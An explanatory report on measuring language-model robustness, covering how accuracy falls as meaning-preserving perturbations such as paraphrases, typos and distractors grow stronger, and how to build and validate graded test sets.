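# How language models lose accuracy as meaning-preserving perturbations grow stronger, with and without adversarial training

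## What a robustness curve shows

A robustness curve plots a language model's accuracy against the strength of changes that preserve a question's meaning, starting from its accuracy on the unchanged questions. Developers usually grade a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. That score covers only one wording of each question. Users word questions their own way, add irrelevant details and paste in text with odd spacing, and a model that got the benchmark's version right can get theirs wrong.

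Here is one short arithmetic problem in four forms:

- Original: Maria buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each box. She gives 5 of the pencils to her brother. How many does she keep?
- Paraphrased: Each box holds 6 pencils, and Maria buys 4 boxes. After handing her brother 5 of the pencils, how many does she still have?
- With an irrelevant sentence: Maria buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each box. Her brother is 9 years old. She gives 5 of the pencils to her brother. How many does she keep?
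- Reformatted: QUESTION // maria buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each box // she gives 5 of the pencils to her brother // how many does she keep?

The answer to every version is 19. The paraphrase, the version with the brother's age and the reformatted version are all meaning-preserving perturbations of the original. Such perturbations change the input but keep the correct answer and the information needed to find it. The sentence about the brother's age is a distractor, which is added text that doesn't affect the answer. Perturbation strength is the distance between the changed input and the original on a stated scale. For example, one distractor might count as strength 1 and five distractors as strength 5.

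Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 problems of this kind correctly, and 82 when they are paraphrased. Its clean accuracy is 90%, and the drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy at the given strength, or 8 percentage points. Some researchers instead report the relative drop, which here is 8/90, or about 9%. For a given absolute drop, the two figures differ more when clean accuracy is lower. A "10% drop" could mean either if the type of drop isn't specified.

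The drop is a net figure, and it can hide a lot of movement. A flip is a change between right and wrong on the same item after perturbation, in either direction. Those 8 points could come from 8 problems that went from right to wrong. They could also come from 12 that went wrong and 4 that came right, which makes 16 flips. With $N$ items, $a$ flips from right to wrong and $b$ flips from wrong to right,

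$$\text{drop} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b}{N}.$$

A perturbation can also change a wrong answer to a right one. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive models are to the form of their prompts, paraphrases written by a language model occasionally raised the scores of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

Accuracy over several variants of each problem can be scored in two ways. Average-case accuracy is the share of variants the model answers correctly, while worst-case accuracy counts a problem only if the model answers every variant correctly. If the model solves the pencil problem when it is paraphrased or reformatted but fails on the variant that mentions the brother's age, the problem scores two-thirds on the first measure and zero on the second. A model with 90% accuracy on each of three variants has an average-case accuracy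 of 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 90% if it fails the same problems each time, but 70% if no two failures fall on the same problem. Adding a fourth variant can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so a worst-case figure means little without the number of variants.

Worst-case accuracy is also much harder to measure than average accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average. But if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Finding rare failures takes a deliberate search, and a better search may find more. Measured worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, unless the tester has tried every allowed change.

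A standard model is trained without deliberately perturbed inputs. In adversarial training, developers search for perturbed inputs that the model handles badly, then train it on those inputs with the correct answers. Perturbation augmentation also trains the model on perturbed inputs, such as text with random typos, but without searching for ones it handles badly.

### Reading the curve

The numbers below are invented. Model A is a standard model, and Model B is the same model after adversarial training.

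| Perturbation strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Model A | 90% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Accuracy of Model B | 86% | 85% | 83% | 80% | 78% |

The curve's starting height is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Model B starts 4 points lower because of its training. Leaving this number out would make B look like an improvement with no drawback.

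The slope of the curve shows how much accuracy a model loses at each step. Model A loses 18 points over the four steps and Model B loses 8, or 4.5 and 2 points per step on average. These averages hide the fact that A's losses grow, from 2 points at the first step to 6 at each of the last two. In real curves, the largest loss can come first instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) applied up to one, two, three or four character-level edits, such as typos, to questions that a model had to sort by type. BERT, a language model from 2018, started at 90.4 and lost 15.8 points with one edit and 18.3 with four, so the first edit accounted for about 86% of the loss. A test at four edits alone would have suggested a loss of four or five points per typo, which greatly understates the effect of the first typo and overstates the effect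 of the others.

A sudden fall in the curve marks a strength that the model can no longer handle. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines the collapse point as the lowest strength level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's clean accuracy. Golsefid tested four models on variants of 100 grade-school maths problems, with five levels for each kind of change. The level at which a model collapsed depended on the kind of change, and GPT-4o-mini failed on added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled cleanly. The collapse point is useful for comparing models of different ability, but like any cutoff, it is sensitive to small differences near the threshold. Model A's threshold is 0.8 × 90 = 72%, and it scores exactly 72% at strength 4, so it has not collapsed, but one more wrong answer would put it below the threshold.

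Model A leads by 1 point at strength 2 and trails by 2 points at strength 3, so the curves cross between those strengths. Which model is better therefore depends on the inputs it will receive. Suppose a share $p$ of real inputs looks like strength 4 and the rest are clean. Model A then averages $90 - 18p$ and Model B averages $86 - 8p$, which are equal at $p = 0.4$. Model B is the better choice only if more than 40% of inputs are that heavily perturbed. This comparison assumes that the gaps between the models are not due to chance. Whether that assumption holds depends on how many questions the test contains and how often the two models fail on the same ones.

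According to *perturber* (2026), which describes a shared software tool for altering test questions, recent research found that a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers first drew these curves for image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so the distance between an altered image and the original is easy to define. The tester sets a budget, written $\varepsilon$, which is the most that any pixel value may change. An attack (a search procedure) then looks within that budget for a version of the image that the classifier gets wrong. The tester counts the images for which the attack finds no such version, then raises the budget and runs the search again.

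Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search and the training down as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner part searches the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that highest loss small on average. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and training it on the altered images the attack found.

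Adversarial training improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 95.2% for the standard network to 87.3%. The strongest attack still reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.8%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, a simple one-step attack reduced a standard network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% against a far stronger attack. But when Mądry and colleagues raised the MNIST perturbation budget above the one used in training, accuracy soon fell sharply, which a test at the training budget alone would have missed.

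Two years later Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. They told researchers to report clean accuracy and to plot accuracy across perturbation budgets, extending the axis until accuracy reaches zero. The plot was meant partly to catch broken tests. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so an attack that succeeds less often at a larger budget must be faulty.

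The other reason to plot a full curve is that rankings depend on the budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 image classifiers and found that which of two defences was more robust could change with the budget. Even for images, the standard ranking still uses a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied that budget for 30 robust classifiers and found that nearly every one changed rank. Under one common measure of distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

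### Why text has no natural budget

The size of a perturbation is hard to measure in text because there is no standard distance between two sentences. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) discuss this problem for machine translation in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They note that readers generally notice even one changed letter, so perturbations can't be limited to changes too small to see, and that a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

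In the pencil problem, changing the 6 to an 8 alters one character and changes the answer from 19 to 27. The paraphrase rearranges most of the problem, but the answer is still 19. Any count of changed characters would therefore rank the paraphrase as the larger edit, even though it preserves the meaning.

So testers have to choose a scale for each kind of change, such as the number of typos or of distractors, and the choice affects what conclusions a curve can support. Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis doesn't change each model's accuracy on a given test or the order of the models. The curves for Models A and B would still cross under any rescaling that keeps the strengths in order, but their slopes and the suddenness of a fall could change. For the same reason, a steeper curve for typos than for distractors is no evidence that typos are worse, since nobody knows how many typos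 equal one distractor.

The numbers on a curve's axis sometimes label different kinds of change rather than increasing strength. One part of Golsefid's test makes maths problems unanswerable in five ways, numbered 1 to 5, and the correct response is to refuse or flag the problem. Golsefid keeps these changes separate because they do not preserve meaning. The models reliably flagged missing information (level 1) but did poorly on impossible premises (level 5). Since these levels pose different kinds of question, a drop between them on a plot does not show the effect of a stronger perturbation.

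Image researchers' sanity checks also need care when applied to text. An image attack with an unlimited budget can turn any picture solid grey, so accuracy must eventually reach its minimum. A meaning-preserving change to text keeps the question answerable at every strength, so an ideal model's curve would be flat. A rise in accuracy at a higher strength doesn't prove that a text test is broken either. If the tester samples paraphrases at each level instead of searching for the worst, the stronger ones may happen to be easier.

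Perhaps because of all this, full curves are scarcer for language models than the image literature would suggest. According to Golsefid, most earlier tests applied each kind of change at only one intensity, which gives a single point on a curve. Combining points from different studies is risky because, as *perturber* notes, each team writes its own version of the same perturbation, and small differences make the results hard to compare.

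### Faults that look like fragility

A benchmark artifact is a measured drop in accuracy caused by the test items, the scoring or the sampling rather than by how the model handles the input. Four faults can produce such a drop.

- Altered answers: a careless edit changes the correct answer or leaves the question without one, and when Moradi and Samwald showed 20 readers texts with words deleted, reordered, negated or replaced by synonyms, the readers judged only 39% still meaningful and consistent with the original label.
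- Rigid scoring: a program marks a right answer wrong because of its form, and Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across 12 prompt templates shrank from 0.28 to 0.005 once a second language model judged the answers by meaning.
- Memorised wording: a model that met the original question in training may recall the answer, which inflates clean accuracy and makes the drop look larger than any weakness in handling new wording.
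- Sampling noise: on a limited set of questions accuracy moves by chance, and in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) a 10% relative fall for the small model LLaMA-3.2-1B was not statistically significant.

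## Building graded test sets that keep the same answer

A graded test set contains the same questions at several perturbation strengths, all scored with one answer key. Building one requires deciding how strong each change is and checking that each changed question still has its original answer. A mistake in either step can distort the robustness curve, whichever model is tested.

### Choosing a strength scale

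For typos and word swaps, the obvious scale is the number of edits. Testers often use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It is easy to compute and reproducible, but it ignores meaning, as the one-character change to the pencil problem showed.

"Number of typos" is also an ambiguous measure, because it can depend on a question's length or be fixed. By default, *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which puts about a dozen typos into the 26-word pencil problem and about 50 into a 100-word question. A fixed count of four typos instead perturbs short questions more heavily than long ones. Both designs are reasonable, but their accuracy curves can't be plotted on the same axis. *perturber* tries to prevent this kind of mismatch by fixing the definitions of 68 perturbations in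 11 families, so that two teams who use the same name apply the same change.

Even perturbations with the same number of edits may affect a model differently. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) gives an example in which the German word "heute" (today) is one token and the misspelling "helte" is two. A typo that breaks up a common word may disturb a model more than a typo in a word that was already in pieces, even when the edit counts are equal.

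Edit counts are of little use for grading paraphrases, and one alternative is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It tracks topic well but can miss a small word that decides the answer. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding filter to remove bad paraphrases of database questions. One original question was "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?" A paraphrase that survived the filter, "From how many unique countries do singers with an age greater than 20 hail?", changed the correct answer from a list of countries to a number.

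Embedding scores also depend on which embedding model produced them, which is one reason Golsefid placed test items by character similarity instead.

Safarzadeh and colleagues measured the strength of a paraphrase by how much it changed the question's sentence structure. A parser turns each question into a tree that shows which word depends on which. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one tree into the other. Between "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?", the branch for "how many singers" stays the same, the verb changes, and "in the database" is new. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the team ranked them by tree edit distance from 1 (closest) to 10 (furthest).

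These ranks can be compared only within one question, because the rank 3 paraphrase of one question may be further from its original than the rank 8 paraphrase of another. For one question about schools, the ten distances, scaled for length, ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so even the rank 1 paraphrase was a substantial rewrite. Tree distance also gives low scores to synonym swaps, including swaps to rare words that a model might misread.

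Distractor tests are usually graded by the number of inserted sentences. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds irrelevant sentences to maths problems at five levels: one sentence, two, three, as many as the problem already had, and twice as many. The pencil problem has three sentences, so its levels add 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6. For a two-sentence problem, they add 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the fourth level adds fewer sentences than the third.

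Counting distractor sentences doesn't measure how tempting each one is. To account for this, Sun and colleagues plotted separate curves for distractors with and without numbers. In a problem about a man who renovates a house, one version adds that he keeps running to exercise, and the other adds that he runs 60 metres each sprint. Golsefid's higher levels have more distractors, which are also harder to tell from the real facts, but the score that assigns the level measures only how much text has changed, so a single well-disguised distractor gets a low level.

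Closely related distractors are also more likely to change the correct answer. Adding "Her brother is 9 years old" to the pencil problem leaves the answer the same, but adding "Maria finds 2 more pencils", which is just as much on topic, changes it to 21.

For formatting, testers can grade changes by counting inserted symbols. *Brittlebench* pads each question with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at either end by default, and varies the number to draw a curve. The count doesn't reflect which symbol the tester inserts, although *Brittlebench* found that large numbers of quotation marks lowered accuracy more than line breaks did. It also leaves out changes that insert nothing. For the reformatted pencil problem, it would include the three added pairs of slashes but not the loss of capital letters.

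### Severity matching

Golsefid comes closest to a common scale, with one formula for all kinds of change:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two texts. In the pencil problem, the sentence about the brother's age scores about 0.10. Changing the 6 to an 8 scores only 0.008, even though it changes the answer.

Two changes with equal scores on this formula may still differ in strength. If a tester adds padding $k$ times as long as the original and leaves the original intact, every original character still matches, so the score is $k/(k+2)$. Doubling the length of a problem ($k=1$) therefore scores one-third. A paraphrase of unchanged length also scores one-third when a third of its characters no longer match. There is no reason to expect these two changes to be equally hard for a model. Golsefid sets separate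 cut-offs for each kind of change, so level 3 for paraphrase is not equivalent to level 3 for padding.

In severity matching, the tester picks a measure of how much a perturbation changes the input, records its value for one kind of perturbation, and tunes another kind to the same value before comparing their effects. The claim that typos reduce accuracy more than word swaps is too vague to test until it specifies a severity, such as a Levenshtein distance of 10. Someone who prefers another measure can then repeat the comparison with that one.

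Srivastava and Chiang matched severity when they trained a model on several kinds of altered text to help it cope with dialects. They measured how much random character noise increased the number of tokens per word, then tuned two other perturbations to produce the same increase. One imitated dialect sounds, and the other split the same letters into different tokens. A fourth perturbation replaced tokens at random without moving the boundaries between them, which left the number of tokens per word unchanged, so they chose a replacement rate of at most 5% by judgement.

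The measure also worked less well in some languages than in others. With noise in a quarter of the words, German went from 1.78 to 1.96 tokens per word, an increase of 10%. Arabic went only from 5.43 to 5.48, because the model already split Arabic almost letter by letter. That change is too small to show whether two perturbations of Arabic text are equally strong.

Matching can also isolate one feature of a perturbation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares random substitutions with those chosen by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to find damaging replacements. Both change the same positions, so any difference in effect comes from the choice of replacement. *SALMAN* (2025) matches groups of inputs instead. It edited the inputs that a method had ranked most and least fragile by the same edit distance, so unequal editing could not explain why one group's outputs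 changed more.

When two models answer the same altered questions, the tester doesn't need to match the strength of the changes. The strength can differ when an attack searches for each model's failures separately. It may need two edits to break a standard model and six to break an adversarially trained one. If the tester reports only that both attacks succeeded, readers can't see that difference.

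### Requested strength and actual strength

A tester who asks for a strong perturbation may not get one. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) introduced C-BOD, which rephrases benchmark questions to test whether a model's score depends on their exact wording. C-BOD controls the strength of the rephrasing through the temperature of the model that does it, which sets how random the model's word choices are. The team described a temperature of 0.1 as minimal change, 0.5 as moderate rewording and 1.5 as aggressive reformulation.

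They also used Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, to measure how similar the rephrased questions were to the originals. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GPQA is a smaller set of hard science questions.

| Test set | Rephrasing model | Temperature | Mean similarity | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.864 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek 3 | 1.0 | 0.883 | 0.922 |
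| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.969 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 | 0.942 | 0.961 |

On MMLU, the set written at temperature 0.5 is further from the original questions than the set written at 1.0. A different model wrote each set, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from temperature and how much from writing style. Cohen-Inger and colleagues still called the 1.0 set the stronger perturbation, although the average accuracy drop was slightly larger on the 0.5 set.

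The GPQA sets are a cleaner test because one model wrote all three. Similarity fell by only 0.012 as temperature tripled from 0.5 to 1.5. The gap between the two MMLU sets was 0.054, more than four times as large. A robustness curve plotted against temperature would have points at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, even though the questions in the three GPQA sets are almost equally close to the originals. A flat curve could then mean either that the model is robust or that the perturbation hardly got stronger.

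This is unsurprising, because a higher temperature makes a model's outputs vary more from one attempt to the next. It isn't an instruction to move further from the original, and C-BOD's written instructions were to keep exactly the same meaning and reading level. Embedding similarity also has faults, as the question about singers showed, but it at least measures the finished text.

The remedy is to generate many candidates, measure each one and sort them by the result. Golsefid did this, so an item requested at level 3 that measured as level 2 went into level 2.

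Sorting by measured strength creates a smaller problem because some questions have no usable version at some levels. In *SPENCE*, the quality filter removed more of the paraphrases of short questions than of long ones. If short questions are also easier, clean accuracy on the questions at rank 10 will differ from that on the whole test. Safarzadeh and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each paraphrase only with its own original. The drop at each strength should always be measured from clean accuracy on the questions that appear at that strength.

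### Checking that the answer survived

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading attacks that swapped words for supposed synonyms until a model failed. The swaps often changed the meaning, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. The team used human surveys to find how similar the words and sentences had to be to preserve the meaning. With these stricter limits, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. The limits also rule out some harmless swaps, so removing the faulty ones may not account for the whole fall.

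*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarises four conditions that Morris and colleagues proposed for a fair attack. The altered text must keep its meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level and not look suspicious. A typo test deliberately breaks the grammar condition, but the meaning condition applies to every test in this report.

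A reliable check that perturbations preserve the answer requires a written rule for what counts as the same answer, a validator that applies the rule to every item, and people who audit a random sample at each perturbation strength.

A perturbed question should count as meaning-preserving only if its correct answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* uses this definition. General similarity ratings are a poor substitute. Michel and colleagues proposed a six-level scale that runs from completely different meaning to essentially equal meaning in well-formed language. A version that differs only in its details gets a 3, whether the changed detail in a maths problem is somebody's name or the number that decides the answer.

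C-BOD's rule rejects a rephrasing for specific faults, such as reversing the logic, turning "if" into "if and only if", replacing a technical term with a vague one, confusing mass with weight, or giving away the answer. Under BenchDrift, a test from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), a rephrasing passes if someone who had seen only the new version would reach the original answer. Changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" passes, but changing "8 days" to "72 hours" fails because 8 days is 192 hours.

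Automatic validators miss different errors depending on how they work. One of Golsefid's checks is entailment, which requires that the original text follow from the new text. This catches a changed number but not an added fact. Adding "Maria finds 2 more pencils" to a pencil problem changes the answer, yet the new text still entails everything in the original. Golsefid therefore used a model judge as well, to confirm that added sentences were irrelevant. Golsefid skipped the entailment check for pure formatting changes, since they leave every word and number in place.

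Human audits need agreement figures, because a rule that two people apply differently isn't much of a rule. Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all items are valid. If two people each mark a random 98% of items as valid without reading them, they will agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

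*Brittlebench* checks for lost meaning more thoroughly than the other two tests. It focuses on the four changes most likely to damage meaning: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A model judge found that five of 2,400 altered questions had lost crucial information, so 99.8% passed. Some failures came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than", or from deleting a word such as "of" in a statement about quantities. Three experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with one another on 89.2% of items (kappa 0.714) and with the model judge on 94.0%.

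These figures are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.2%. If the judge flagged almost nothing and the experts disagreed with it on 6% of items, the experts must have flagged nearly all of those items. A kappa of 0.714 with 89.2% agreement on a yes-or-no question implies even more flags, on about a quarter of the items. The team may have calculated kappa on something other than the yes-or-no labels, such as the type of error. Either way, 99.8% is a model judge's pass rate, and the experts' was probably several points lower.

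For paraphrases, *Brittlebench* included deliberately bad examples as about 5% of the sample. This kept the raters' standards consistent when about 98% of ratings were in the top two of five grades. Known bad items are also a good way to test an automatic validator. If 5% of candidates are faulty and the validator catches four-fifths of them, about 1% of the items it passes are still faulty.

C-BOD's validator, a reasoning model from OpenAI, found errors or insufficient similarity in 1 to 2% of rephrasings. The team repaired these and manually reviewed about 20% of the MMLU questions and 50% of the GPQA questions, focusing on items with low similarity or a negative verdict. That focus is sensible for making repairs, but it can't show how many faults remain among the other items. The team reported no agreement figures. They also revised the rephrasing instructions until the validator passed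 everything, so its final score of 100% is not independent evidence that the rephrasings preserve meaning.

At least one of the six failures that Cohen-Inger and colleagues print as examples is doubtful. In the original maths question, as printed, 7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer equals 4, or $7y = 4$. The rephrased version drops the reciprocal, which makes it a different question, $7/y = 4$. The original may be misprinted, since neither equation has a whole-number solution.

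BenchDrift relies entirely on models as generator, validator and judge. Thakur and colleagues ran no human validation, which they call the most important open question about their exact figures. When they repeated the test with other models in these roles, the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, but the average share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one version fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the size of the effect, though agreement between models can't rule out a mistake that they all share.

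One of their printed examples raises the same doubt. The original problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. The reworded version, printed with parts omitted, is a series of questions about the books, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. That reply was correct if the omitted parts don't restate the thicknesses.

### Error rates at each strength

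To interpret an accuracy curve, readers need to know the share of questions damaged at each perturbation strength, not just across the whole test. Stronger perturbations have more chances to damage a question, so damaged questions may be concentrated at the highest strengths, where accuracy is expected to fall anyway. *Brittlebench* plotted curves over increasing numbers of typos but did not report the share of damaged questions for each number.

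Safarzadeh and colleagues came closer by showing people the paraphrases at ranks 1, 5 and 10 for 100 questions, without revealing the ranks. People judged more than 85% of the 300 pairs equivalent, and the share did not vary systematically with rank. A constant share of faulty items would lower accuracy at every strength above zero, but would not make it fall further as strength increased. However, with 100 pairs at each rank, chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 percentage points between two ranks, so the check could have missed a moderate increase in faults.

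Some of the faults are easy to see. One original question asks about a particular kind of school, District Community Day Schools, in a Californian county. All ten of its paraphrases, including the one ranked closest to the original, ask about schools in general.

Small audits can also make a test set look cleaner than it is. If people check 100 items and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 items with no faults at each perturbation strength.

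### How faulty items lower measured accuracy

The effect of faulty items is simple to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of items whose answer has changed or disappeared, and let $A$ be the model's accuracy on the valid items. Let $g$ be the rate at which the model's answers to faulty items happen to match the old answer key. Valid items contribute $(1-e)A$ to the score and faulty ones contribute $eg$, so

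$$\text{observed accuracy} = (1-e)A + eg.$$

Subtracting this from $A$ gives the size of the error:

$$A - \text{observed accuracy} = e(A-g).$$

Suppose a model answers 88% of questions correctly however they are worded, but 5% of the altered questions are faulty. If the model matches the old key on 25% of the faulty questions, as it would by guessing among four options, its observed accuracy is 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 25 = 84.85%. The test shows a drop of about 3 points even though the model is not brittle.

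If the share of faulty items grows with strength, the same model produces a convincing robustness curve:

| Perturbation strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy on valid items | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Observed accuracy | 88.0% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 81.7% |

A tester who has audited the items can use the observed accuracy to estimate accuracy on the valid ones. The audit gives $e$, the share of faulty items, but $g$, the rate at which the model matches the old key on those items, is usually unknown. If observed accuracy is 84.85% and 5% of items are faulty, accuracy on the valid items must be between 84.1% (if the model matched the old key on every faulty item) and 89.3% (if it never did). This range of about 5 points is larger than many of the drops that researchers report.

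Setting $g$ to zero may be wrong even when a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. When Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from maths problems, the models still produced the original answer 20 to 40% of the time. The remaining text often makes the question easy to guess, and a model may also remember the problem from training.

Faulty items lower some models' scores more than others'. With the same $e$ and $g$, a model with 50% accuracy loses 1.25 points, while the 88% model loses 3.15. Cohen-Inger and colleagues found larger drops in more accurate models. Leftover faulty items would produce the same pattern, although the team's repairs probably left too few to explain all of it. A model that reads the paraphrase carefully can also score lower than one that doesn't. When the paraphrase asked how many countries the singers came from, the model wrote a correct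 database query for the number, but the answer in the old key was a list.

Worst-case accuracy is especially sensitive to faulty variants, because one is enough to fail a problem. BenchDrift keeps an average of about 20 variants per problem. If 1% of them are faulty, and the faults are randomly distributed, about 18% of problems contain at least one. Attacks that search for failures also tend to find faulty items first, because a question whose answer has changed can easily make a model look wrong.

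Training on perturbed inputs can teach a model to ignore changes that matter if the training set contains faulty items that keep their old answers. That raises $g$, so the model scores better on a test with similar faults and looks more robust than it is. A tester can check for this by adding questions deliberately edited to change the answer, with a corrected key. In the pencil problem, a model that still answers 19 after the 6 becomes an 8 has learned to ignore the edit.

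## How accuracy changes when questions are paraphrased

Careful paraphrasing usually lowers a language model's average accuracy by a few percentage points. Individual answers change much more often than that, but some go from wrong to right, which partly offsets those that go from right to wrong. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers every version of it correctly, accuracy can fall by more than half. The drop depends heavily on how the tester rewrote the questions and how many versions each question has.

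### One rewording of each question

In the C-BOD tests, Cohen-Inger and colleagues gave 27 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, the original MMLU questions and two rephrased sets, one written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other by DeepSeek 3. Each set contained one rephrased version of each question. The answer options stayed the same, and the models had to reply with a single letter. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.15% on the Claude set and 1.87% on the DeepSeek set. These are relative drops, so a model that starts at 60% would lose about 1.3 points on the Claude set and 1.1 on the DeepSeek set. The drop was statistically significant for 22 models on the Claude set and 20 on the DeepSeek set, and no model improved significantly on either.

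The main results table behind these averages contains errors. It lists each model's accuracy and the number of correct answers it lost, and the two often disagree. Gemma-12B's accuracy on the Claude set is slightly higher than on the original (68.77% against 68.71%), yet the table also has it losing 320 correct answers. Gemma-4B seems to fall by 12 points, but its count of 222 lost answers is only 1.6% of the roughly 14,000 questions. The average of the table's own percentage column is 2.31% for the Claude set and 1.95% for the DeepSeek set, slightly more than the averages in the text. An average loss of about 2% is still a fair summary, but a single row is only worth quoting if its accuracy and its count agree. These four models pass that check on both sets:

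| Model | Original MMLU | Claude set | DeepSeek set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 63.19% | 60.63% | 60.55% |
| Yi-9B | 66.38% | 65.17% | 65.20% |
| Apollo-7B | 67.81% | 65.42% | 64.96% |
| Starling-7B | 59.41% | 58.15% | 58.09% |

The team also ran five OpenAI models on the Claude set, with consistent results. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate and had the smallest relative drop, 2.44%, from 90.56% to 88.35%. GPT-4o-mini had the largest relative drop, 3.46%, from 74.96% to 72.37%.

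Larger drops tend to come from studies with weaker checks on the paraphrases. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions. Each model answered paraphrases written by the other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Automatic checks required each paraphrase to be long enough and to differ from the original, but did not compare their meanings. On inspection, Navarro Carranza found some paraphrases that added or left out information, so part of the drop probably comes from altered questions.

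The reply format may also matter. *Prompt PerturbAItions* added one irrelevant word to the question instead of paraphrasing it. The effects were smaller and mostly not significant when models could answer freely instead of with a single token. C-BOD used single-letter replies, so it may overstate the loss of accuracy for a model that can write out its reasoning.

### Does more rewording cost more accuracy?

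C-BOD's test on GPQA, the smaller set of hard science questions, is its closest approximation to a robustness curve. One model rephrased all 546 questions at three temperatures, and six models answered every set. The drops below are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop at 0.5 | Drop at 1.0 | Drop at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.25% | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
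| Gemma 7B | 46.52% | 4.9 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3B | 36.45% | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 21.06% | −0.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 16.85% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 56.04% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

No model's drop grows at both steps. The average drop over the six models rises from 2.8 to 3.2 to 3.8 points, but nearly all of the second increase comes from Gemma 7B. Without it, the average goes from 2.4 to 2.9 and then stays there. One point is five or six questions on a test of this size, so chance could easily produce differences like these.

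Two of the models also score below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, at 16.85%, probably gave many replies that the scoring program couldn't parse as an answer letter, so we can't infer much about the effect of paraphrasing from its drops in accuracy.

The test therefore doesn't show that the drop grows with the temperature setting. Raising the temperature barely increased how much the questions differed from the originals, so the test also doesn't show that models can handle heavy rewording.

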